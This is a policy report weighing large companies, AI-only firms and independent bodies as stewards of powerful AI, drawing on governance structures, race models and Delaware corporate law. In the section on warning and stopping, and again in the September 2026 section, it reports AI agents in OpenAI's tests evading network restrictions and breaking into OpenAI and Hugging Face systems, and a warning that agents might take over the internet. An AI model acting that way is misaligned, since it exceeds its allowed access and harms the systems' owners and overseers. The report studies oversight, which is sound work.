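# Large corporations or independent bodies as stewards of powerful AI

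## Who controls advanced AI today, and what a trustworthy steward would need

A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable AI systems. Their executives and directors decide how to build a new model, which tests to run on it, when to release it and what customers may do with it. Governments set some limits and outside researchers run some of the tests, but as of late 2026 the companies have the final say over most of these decisions. In this report, a steward is whoever has that final say.

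People argue about who should control powerful AI partly because those who would suffer most from a bad decision have no part in making it. Reuters, in a report carried by KSL, recalled Anthropic's warning that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, very few of whom own shares in the company. Economists call a transaction's costs and benefits to outsiders externalities, and the dispute over stewardship is largely about which kind of organisation will take them seriously when doing so costs money.

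### Three claims

Some people argue that large companies make safer stewards than small ones because more people watch them. Reporters follow them, thousands of employees can object or leak, and shareholders have reason to fear a disaster because their savings are at stake. A start-up with forty employees could do something reckless before anyone outside heard of it.

The profit claim is a reply to this. Shareholders mostly watch their returns, so their attention may push a company towards haste, and employees who own shares have the same incentive. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, gave OpenAI as an example in February 2026. In its tax filing for 2022, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 omitted both the word "safely" and the clause about returns.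 Ebrahim reads the edit as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. But the edit is weak evidence that OpenAI's conduct has changed, and Ebrahim also reports that the terms of its 2025 restructuring require its for-profit board to consider only the mission, not money, when it decides on safety and security. Much depends on whether a board would follow such terms when doing so would cost investors billions.

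The independence claim is that bodies that gain nothing from an AI developer's sales would be better stewards of powerful AI, whether they controlled it themselves or held a veto over its use.

All three claims could be true at once. A giant company might be a safer steward than a start-up but a worse one than a public laboratory. The independence claim also doesn't follow from the profit claim. Even if profit makes companies careless, an independent body might be no more careful, or might not know enough to act carefully.

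### The companies and their legal forms

Shareholders own a company. They share in its profits and elect its board of directors, in most companies with one vote per share. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. In an ordinary American company, they serve the company and its shareholders. A listed company is one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Americans also call it a "public company", but the term does not mean that the government owns it.

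Three departures from this pattern matter for AI. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects, though the board decides how to weigh them. Under nonprofit control, an organisation with no owners to pay has the right to appoint a company's directors, even if it holds only a minority of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, came out of the 2025 restructuring with 26% of OpenAI's stock and the right to appoint the whole board. When Ebrahim looked, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Dual-class shares give some holders far more votes than their financial stake would. Google and Facebook both created such shares before they listed, as Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the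 company* recounts, and their founders kept control after outsiders bought in.

Alphabet, Google's parent, is the clearest example of a diversified firm, a large company that earns most of its money from something other than selling AI models. Advertising pays for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also use income from older businesses to train models. All four companies are publicly traded, but outside investors hold most of the votes only at Microsoft and Amazon. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about 52.7% of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

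SpaceX gives its founder, Elon Musk, even more control. The rocket company acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), estimated that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. His special shares also let him elect a majority of the board.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations whose only business is their AI models. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, in the largest share offering on record. Buyers got a share in the profits but little say in how the company is run. Anthropic created five classes of common stock in its filing and put only one on sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A trust elects four of the seven directors, and a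 company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, although the co-founders own only about 10% of the stock.

OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June and said at the time that there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). It has since delayed the listing and gone back to private investors for money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives 2027 as the earliest likely date.

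These groups overlap through ownership. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring. A diversified firm that loses customers to an AI-only rival may recover part of the loss if it owns shares in that rival. These stakes therefore weaken the contrast between cautious large companies and ambitious newcomers.

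In China, too, the developers include diversified listed firms, such as the online retailer Alibaba, and private companies, such as DeepSeek. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) described DeepSeek as close to raising $12 billion in October. Outsiders know much less about who can overrule the managers there, and most research on AI company governance concerns American companies.

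### What "large" means

The size claim is ambiguous because "large" can refer to a company's market value, how diversified its income is, or how many outsiders watch it. A company can be large in one of these respects and small in another.

Reports of Anthropic's market value, the total price of its shares, vary widely, partly because some count only existing shares while others add those that would exist if every option and convertible note became stock (the "fully diluted" count). At the close of the first day of trading, the two methods gave about $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that the shares had risen to $121.04 by 3 December, which put the company at about $1.6 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, down from the $1.4 trillion it had first sought (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion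 value*).

For comparison, Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) puts Apple's market value at $5.04 trillion and its weight in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on that exchange, at 13%. Microsoft's weight is 8.95% and Meta's is 4.14%. If weights were proportional to market value, Microsoft would be worth about $3.5 trillion and Meta about $1.6 trillion. Weights track market value only loosely, so these estimates are rough, but they show that Anthropic is now in Meta's range and that neither of the AI-only firms is a small company.

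Diversified income matters because a company with other sources of money can hold back a risky model and still pay its bills. SpaceX has such income. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, brought in nearly 70% of revenue in 2025, while its AI business lost $6.4 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic has no comparable second business. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. The Tech Portal puts its commitments to buy and lease, nearly all for computing, at about $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, and Anthropic has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. On those numbers, a delay of a few months would not ruin it. But the other $825 billion or so must come from future sales or new investors, and both depend on the models continuing to sell.

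The usual overview of outside scrutiny is GCRI's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, which summarises a 2021 survey by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum. They name nine kinds of actor that can influence an AI company: its managers, its workers, investors, business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media and governments. They did not try to measure how well any of these actors succeeds. That gap matters for the size claim, which holds only if the watchers are numerous and also change decisions.

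Anthropic's listing shows how ownership can be separate from control. Its shares join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, and a JPMorgan analyst expects funds that track the index to buy more than $12 billion of them. Those funds must buy the shares whatever they think of the company, and the shares on sale cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Anthropic will gain many indirect owners, few of whom will have a reason to study its safety practices or the means to change them.

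### Four kinds of independent body

The term "independent body" is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means an organisation that can judge or overrule an AI developer and does not gain financially from the developer's sales, but people use it for at least four different arrangements.

One kind of steward is a mission guardian, which sits inside the company's own structure and has power over the board for the sake of a stated mission. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are both mission guardians, though the foundation's 26% stake means it gains financially when OpenAI sells more, so by the strict definition it is not independent. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests models and reports what it finds, usually with the developer's permission. A regulator has legal powers over every developer within its borders, including unwilling ones. A public developer would build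 the systems itself with public money, much as the European laboratory CERN builds particle accelerators. It would have no sales to protect, but it would be both builder and steward, so someone else would still have to check its work.

### Being able to warn and being able to stop

These bodies differ most in what they can do when they disagree with the developer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also answer for any failure to act. By this definition, an auditor who can only publish an alarming report has no control, however good the report. According to the paper, different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability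 to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the definition to a promise that Anthropic made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic likened the plan to bank supervision. They answer that bank supervisors have three things the evaluators lack. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor follows escalating steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and everybody knows the next step in advance. As a last step, the supervisor can act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. As of October, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

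They propose paying the supervisors from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and giving them the power to halt any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment.

Authority alone would not be enough, as the paper's examples show. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Information can also arrive too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what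 it meant only after an audit in July. Until then, an outside supervisor with the right to stop the tests would have had no reason to act, unless it had understood the traffic better than the engineers did.

The paper's historical support is weaker than its definition. It collects fifty older mechanisms for saying no, from the veto of the Roman tribunes to the cord a Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. Because these were chosen as illustrations, they cannot show how often such mechanisms fail. The paper acknowledges that all fifty dealt with slower and mostly reversible dangers, and that a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

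### Yardsticks and evidence

Six yardsticks follow from all this, and they apply to a company's board as much as to a regulator:

- access to information, meaning sight of test results, incidents and unreleased models before the decision;
- authority to stop training, release or use, as opposed to a right to advise;
- freedom from financial interest in the developer's sales;
- something to lose, such as a post, a licence or a reputation, if the steward lets a dangerous decision through;
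- technical capacity to understand the system and to judge what the developer's staff report;
- answerability to the people whom the decision affects, including those who never bought anything.

Some of these requirements conflict. Shareholders could lose a lot in a catastrophe but also gain a lot from a fast release, while a panel of unpaid experts may have no stake in either. Technical capacity is hard to combine with independence because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, the people able to do the work have often worked for an AI company or will do so later. No steward is likely to score well on all six requirements.

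Several kinds of evidence bear on that comparison, and none settles it alone. Economic theory can show which incentives follow from given assumptions, but seldom how strong they are in a real company. The law sets out what directors may and must do, but not what they will do under pressure. Experiments can isolate how a profit motive affects the care people take, though usually with small sums and among strangers, not with colleagues and careers at stake. Other hazardous industries have decades of accident records, but their technologies changed slowly enough for regulators to learn from the accidents. Comparisons of AI companies address the subject directly, but there are only a few such companies, and outsiders can score mostly what the companies publish. Case histories show how a board or regulator behaved when it mattered, but people tend to write up the dramatic cases, and a quiet refusal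 that prevented a disaster may leave no record.

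## What economic theory predicts about size, competition and ownership

A company has a financial reason to be careful when carelessness would cost it more than care does. The economic case for large firms as stewards is mostly that they have more to lose. A large firm has more assets for a court to take. It sells other products under the same name, so an accident with one can drive customers away from all of them. If it is diversified, it can afford to miss a release. It can also spread the cost of safety work over more sales. A safety team that costs $100 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but a start-up with $50 million in sales could not afford it.

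Some AI safety writers conclude that a laboratory has better incentives inside a diversified firm than on its own. Staff at Google DeepMind own Alphabet shares, whose price has depended mostly on advertising, while a researcher at an AI-only firm may have nearly all their wealth depend on the next model. These writers usually cite Google's caution over chatbots before ChatGPT came out. The argument is weaker now because investors increasingly value Alphabet for its AI too.

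Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, made a broader case for company leadership in a 2018 talk, comparing companies with governments rather than large companies with small ones. She argued that governments were too slow and knew too little to lead in the early years, while the AI laboratories had the expertise and already worked across borders. She assumed that companies care about profit, and argued that profit could push them towards what the public wants. A company that ignores the public invites clumsy regulation, such as the product bans and export controls that have cost biotechnology firms money. It also loses customers and employees, and in the longer run it needs a stable world to sell in. Her best example of companies going first was a group of firms that make DNA to order, which voluntarily began screening for malicious buyers a couple of years before the practice became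 US policy.

All this depends on public anger affecting the company's finances, and Leung acknowledged that it might not. She said some companies care little and "can get away with it", and she had no answer to what anyone could do if the laboratories chose badly. One commenter replied that she had compared companies with a caricature of regulation. The commenter argued that a regulator can set the outcome, leave the method to the firm and make senior people legally responsible, as Britain's nuclear regulator does.

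An audience member also asked about small companies, pointing out that Facebook is always under scrutiny, whereas Cambridge Analytica, a small data firm, folded when its conduct came to light.

### Firms with too little to lose

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they may cause. Bankruptcy caps such a firm's losses, so it has less reason to prevent the harm.

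Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It is worth buying from society's point of view, because it prevents $100 million of expected harm (1% of $10 billion). If courts make firms pay for whatever harm they cause, a firm with $100 billion in assets would buy the safeguard, because it would save the firm $100 million in expected liability. A firm with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, so the safeguard would save it just $10 million and it would not buy it. Only firms with more than $5 billion in assets would save more than the safeguard costs.

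Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so buying the safeguard frees it from liability. The safeguard then eliminates the firm's 2% chance of paying instead of halving it, which lowers the break-even point to $2.5 billion. The firm with $1 billion still doesn't buy it.

Now raise the harm to $10 trillion, beyond any firm's assets.

| Size of the harm | Value of the safeguard to society | Value to a firm with $100 billion | Value to a firm with $1 billion |
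|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The large firm still buys the $50 million safeguard. But it would refuse an equally effective one that cost $2 billion, even though society would gain fifty times that amount. For the smaller accident, the large firm takes account of all the harm and the small firm takes account of a tenth. For the larger one, those shares fall to 1% and 0.01%. The large firm is still more careful, but its advantage shrinks to almost nothing relative to the total harm.

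Market value is a poor guide to how much a firm could pay in damages. Most of Anthropic's market value depends on expected future sales, and a catastrophe caused by its models would wipe that value out before any victim reached a court. The prospect of that loss should deter the owners, but the victims could not collect the lost value. An advertising or retail business would be more likely to survive and pay, which is a reason to prefer diversified firms to firms that are valuable but not diversified.

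Governments can require firms to carry insurance, which gives insurers a reason to monitor them. This helps only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is, and no insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss. Large firms can also limit their liability by placing hazardous work in a subsidiary with few assets, a practice economists have looked for in other industries' accident records. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no courts would remain to impose liability. Executives would still have a strong motive for care because they would die too, but this applies as much to a start-up's founder as to Alphabet's board.

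### Reputation, and what a giant can absorb

Reputation might fill part of the gap left by lawsuits, because a company can lose customers without being sued. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm keeps up its quality as long as the future profits it would lose by cheating exceed what it would save. A diversified firm has more future profit at risk, because people who stop trusting its AI may also leave its email and cloud services.

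Concern for reputation works best against failures that are frequent and visible. A company that runs a 2% risk of disaster every year has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. At a 1% risk, the chance is 90%. After ten quiet years, customers could hardly tell the two companies apart. Reputation should therefore make a large firm careful about a chatbot that insults people, but much less careful about a flaw that might cause a disaster once in fifty years.

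Size also weakens some penalties. Based on its third-quarter figures, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day, so a $50 million fine would cost it less than seven hours' revenue. The same fine would close most start-ups. A fine that rose with the harm would solve this if the law allowed a large enough fine.

A large firm can spend its money on lobbyists as well as safety staff. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, argued that a handful of firms control the computing infrastructure, data and labour that AI needs, and that they use their economic power to keep policy from disturbing their business. The piece gives no cases, but the incentive is clear, because weakening a rule saves a large firm more than a small one, while a lobbyist costs both about the same. This complicates Leung's argument that companies serve the public by engaging early with regulation, since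 they could also use early engagement to weaken the rules.

A firm's size also affects who inside it feels responsible. By the time a model is ready for release, hundreds of earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, may have settled whether to release it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, so that responsibility is not lost in committees. Such a decision may put the company's assets at risk but not the career of the person making it. The calculation in the table assumes a single decision-maker who bears the whole loss, which is less realistic the larger the firm.

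### Why rivals make each other less careful

So far we have considered each company's decisions in isolation. But a careful company may lose its market to a careless one, and economists have modelled this competition as a race.

The best-known version, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a ceiling, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When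 μ is high, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by lowering its safety.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team already wins one race in n, and making those wins riskier lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. It stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With more teams, each is more likely to lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking risks. When μ/(en) is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

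Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Setting μ = 2 and e = 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has reason to cut corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. But when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

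The model represents the number of teams but not their size. If large firms came about through mergers, there would be fewer racers and usually less risk, but this is separate from the argument that large firms have more to lose. In the model, five large firms would still race harder than two start-ups. The model is also very simple, in that the teams choose once, nobody regulates them, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

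*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It goes too fast because it wants the commercial prize, and because it counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would also destroy its rivals' businesses. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint interest would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, while leaving it free to race, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

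The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose the assumed speed. The comparisons between cases are therefore more informative than the numbers themselves. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

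Gan also found that one kind of openness helps. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn where their rivals stand but do not get what their rivals have, so the two results are compatible. When companies try to agree on a pace, secrecy prevents them from telling who is keeping to it. According to Gan, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in a two-firm model that hidden capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain.

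### What the laboratory heads said in September 2026

The heads of the leading laboratories have described their position in similar terms. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of AI agents might do. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by that evening Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay or its direction.

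According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders' message is that none of them can slow down alone. That is stronger than what some of them said. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators did not depend on rivals. He wrote that only the next step, which includes limits on the rate of progress, "requires industry-wide coordination". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, the laboratories could in theory slow down at any time. OpenAI had done so that summer, when it paused part of its training and stopped work on its next model after the Hugging Face incident, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight.

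Elsewhere, Rosenbacke and colleagues say more precisely that each company can slow its own pace but not the others'. That matches the race models, in which a team can always choose more safety, but it will then win less often, and the winner may be no safer than before.

It is also convenient for a company to believe this. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to make the regulator serve the industry. The economic models cannot show whether he was right, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both keep racing while they asked for a common rule.

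Such a rule faces its own obstacles. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and Holland & Knight warn that a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement under the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute. Amodei wants the government's help with this. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Amodei also wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allows.

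In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia accepted safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, it might reduce risk by improving safety work, but it would not slow the race because each laboratory would gain as much from speed as before.

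### Private, nonprofit and public owners

The arguments about racing and limited assets both assume an owner who wants profit. The standard analysis of whether a different owner would behave differently is *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. It examines when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a company to do it. The answer depends on what a contract can specify. A prison contract can fix the number of beds, but it cannot fully describe how well the guards should judge when to use force.

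Suppose a manager could spend $5 million worth of effort devising a cost cut that saves $10 million but causes a loss of quality worth $9 million, in ways the contract does not cover. Society would lose $4 million overall. A private owner would go ahead with the cut because they keep the whole saving and gain $5 million after effort. A public manager needs the government's approval and would get at most a share of the $1 million left after the quality loss, which is too little to justify the effort.

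Now suppose $8 million of effort could produce an improvement worth $20 million. The private owner can bargain with the government for half of that, $10 million, and so does the work. The government could replace a public manager and still keep the idea, so the manager might get only a quarter, $5 million, and does not do the work. So private owners cut costs too far but also innovate more. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that public provision is better where cuts that no contract can prevent would do serious damage and innovation matters little.

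Powerful AI fits only half of this theory's case for public ownership. Nobody can write down in advance every test that a new kind of model will need, so a profit-seeking developer can save money in ways outsiders cannot see. But safety also depends on new methods, and the theory predicts that a public manager has less reason to invent them. The theory also assumes that the government is the customer. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and individuals, who may not care about risks to other people, so regulation has to do what the contract does in the theory.

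Nonprofits are a third possibility. Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) argues that they arise where buyers cannot check what they are paying for. Someone who donates to famine relief abroad, for example, cannot see whether the food arrives. The owners of a for-profit relief company could keep the money. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, so those people have less to gain from cheating and donors trust the organization more.

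People who use an AI model are in a similar position, since they can judge its answers but not how thoroughly the company tested it for dangerous abilities. Hansmann's nonprofits protect the people who pay, but an AI disaster would also harm people who never paid. A nonprofit also cannot sell investors a share of its profits, so it would struggle to pay for computing on Anthropic's scale. And a ban on paying out profits does not stop managers from wanting prestige or wanting to be first.

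Economists have long-standing objections to public ownership as well. Managers have little reason to cut costs when they keep none of the savings, and a public body that overspends can usually expect the treasury to rescue it. Suppliers, unions and ministers may turn it to their own ends. Public bodies also tend to be given conflicting goals. A public AI laboratory, such as some people have proposed, might have to be safe, bring jobs to a region, serve the armed forces and stay ahead of China, and its managers could excuse failure at one by pointing to the others.

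The mandate to stay ahead of China matters most for safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that minds losing can cut corners on safety even if it doesn't want profit. Rival governments may well mind losing more than rival companies do, in which case public ownership would make the race worse even though it removed the profit motive.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These theories predict different outcomes, and some of the differences should show up in the records of other industries and of the AI companies.

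- If limited assets make firms careless, small firms should have more accidents for the same amount of hazardous work, and large firms should move such work into subsidiaries with few assets. The difference should be greatest for harms that a large firm could just about pay for.
- If reputation is what restrains large firms, they should hold back products that might embarrass them in public, but take no special care over rare dangers that customers cannot see.
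- If rivalry matters more than size, companies of every size should shorten their testing when a competitor is close, and a diversified firm's caution should fade once someone else takes the lead. Promises to slow down should hold only while rivals keep them too.
- If Hart, Shleifer and Vishny are right, owners who seek profit should economise on safety work that nobody outside can measure and keep up the work that outsiders do measure. Public owners should make fewer of these cuts and also fewer improvements.
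- If Hansmann is right, nonprofit control should make a developer more trustworthy for as long as it can pay its own way, and the strain should begin when it needs investors.

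## What profit obligations require, and what experiments show about profit and care

American law mostly does not require a company to earn as much as it can, though many people believe it does. It comes close to requiring this when a company is for sale. If the law always required it, directors who held back a dangerous but lucrative model would risk losing a lawsuit, and the profit claim would need little further support. Delaware's rules matter most, because it is the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies.

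### What the courts require

The case people usually cite on profit obligations is *Dodge v. Ford* (1919). In 1916 Henry Ford announced that the Ford Motor Company would stop paying special dividends and spend the money on new factories and cheaper cars. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. Ford weakened his case by testifying that the company's profits were too high. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million and declared that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. But the judges refused to stop the new factories because they did not consider themselves business experts.

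Delaware's judges have turned the same reluctance into a doctrine, the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and they uphold any decision that has a rational business purpose. A shareholder can defeat the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision stood to gain from it personally.

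Suppose delaying a risky model would cost a company $3 billion in sales but cut the chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. If a disaster would cost the company $100 billion, the delay saves it $4 billion on average, leaving shareholders $1 billion better off. If most of the harm would fall on outsiders and the company would lose only $25 billion, the delay saves it $1 billion on average, leaving shareholders $2 billion worse off. In theory, the directors of an ordinary company should release the model in the second case. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, and a board that preferred to wait could nearly always give a long-term business reason, such as avoiding lawsuits or stricter regulation. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), argues that directors who think unsafe AI is bad for business breach no duty by acting on that belief. He notes that some scholars think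 shareholders can enforce the duty to maximise their wealth only against directors who openly admit to ignoring it.

The people who ran craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, made that sort of admission. After eBay bought a minority stake and launched a competing service, the majority shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, responded with several measures, including a "poison pill" that in effect stopped eBay from selling its stake as one block. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture from a future owner who would try to make more money from it. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most company disputes, cancelled the pill. It held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximising shareholders' wealth.

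But the judge did not order craigslist to charge for its listings. He reviewed the poison pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision because people in power can use pills to entrench themselves. He wrote that under the business judgment rule, the court does not question a rational judgment that higher wages or charitable gifts will eventually benefit shareholders. A decision to delay an AI model would normally get this more lenient review.

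Miller (2023) argues that Delaware settled long ago that directors must always manage a company for its shareholders' benefit. He may well be right about the duty, but even a strict legal duty can be very hard to enforce.

The duty also does not cover the harm a company does to its shareholders' other investments. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most of Meta's investors hold shares across the whole economy, so they lose when Meta profits at the economy's expense. He noted that Meta had cited $5 billion of spending on safety but spent $44 billion in 2021 buying back its own shares. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the case, holding that directors serve shareholders only as investors in that one company. Founders who want a broader duty can write one into the company's charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities*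 (2024) interprets the decision as allowing boards to reduce harm to outsiders but not requiring them to. The lack of a requirement is the more worrying part for AI, because a board can ignore a risk to the public without breaching its duty to shareholders, provided the risk to the company itself is small.

The law is strictest when a company is for sale. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (1986). Terrell (2024) explains in *Revlon in Review* that once a company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable, directors must seek the highest price for its shareholders. They may consider other people's interests only if shareholders get some related benefit, and shareholders who are bought out for cash have no long-term stake through which to receive one. A board that wanted to sell its models to the more careful of two bidders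 for less money would have a weak legal case.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because the offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. His claim goes further than *Revlon*, which applies only once a company is for sale. But a board that fights off a bidder has to justify doing so by its shareholders' interests, and Twitter's board could hardly have called the bid too low. Meta and Alphabet can't be forced into a sale this way, because no bidder can win control without the founders' votes.

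### What public benefit status changes

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives the board of such a company more discretion, because shareholders' returns are only one of the interests it must balance. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. In the example above, its directors could delay the model and openly acknowledge that this would cost shareholders $2 billion. They could also consider more than price when choosing between two bidders.

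But they could equally well release the model. The statute treats directors as having done their duty to shareholders if the decision was informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with a billion dollars of stock can count as disinterested when deciding whether to postpone a launch. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to meet the balancing requirement have not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so shareholders who won such a case could often get a court order but no money from the directors.

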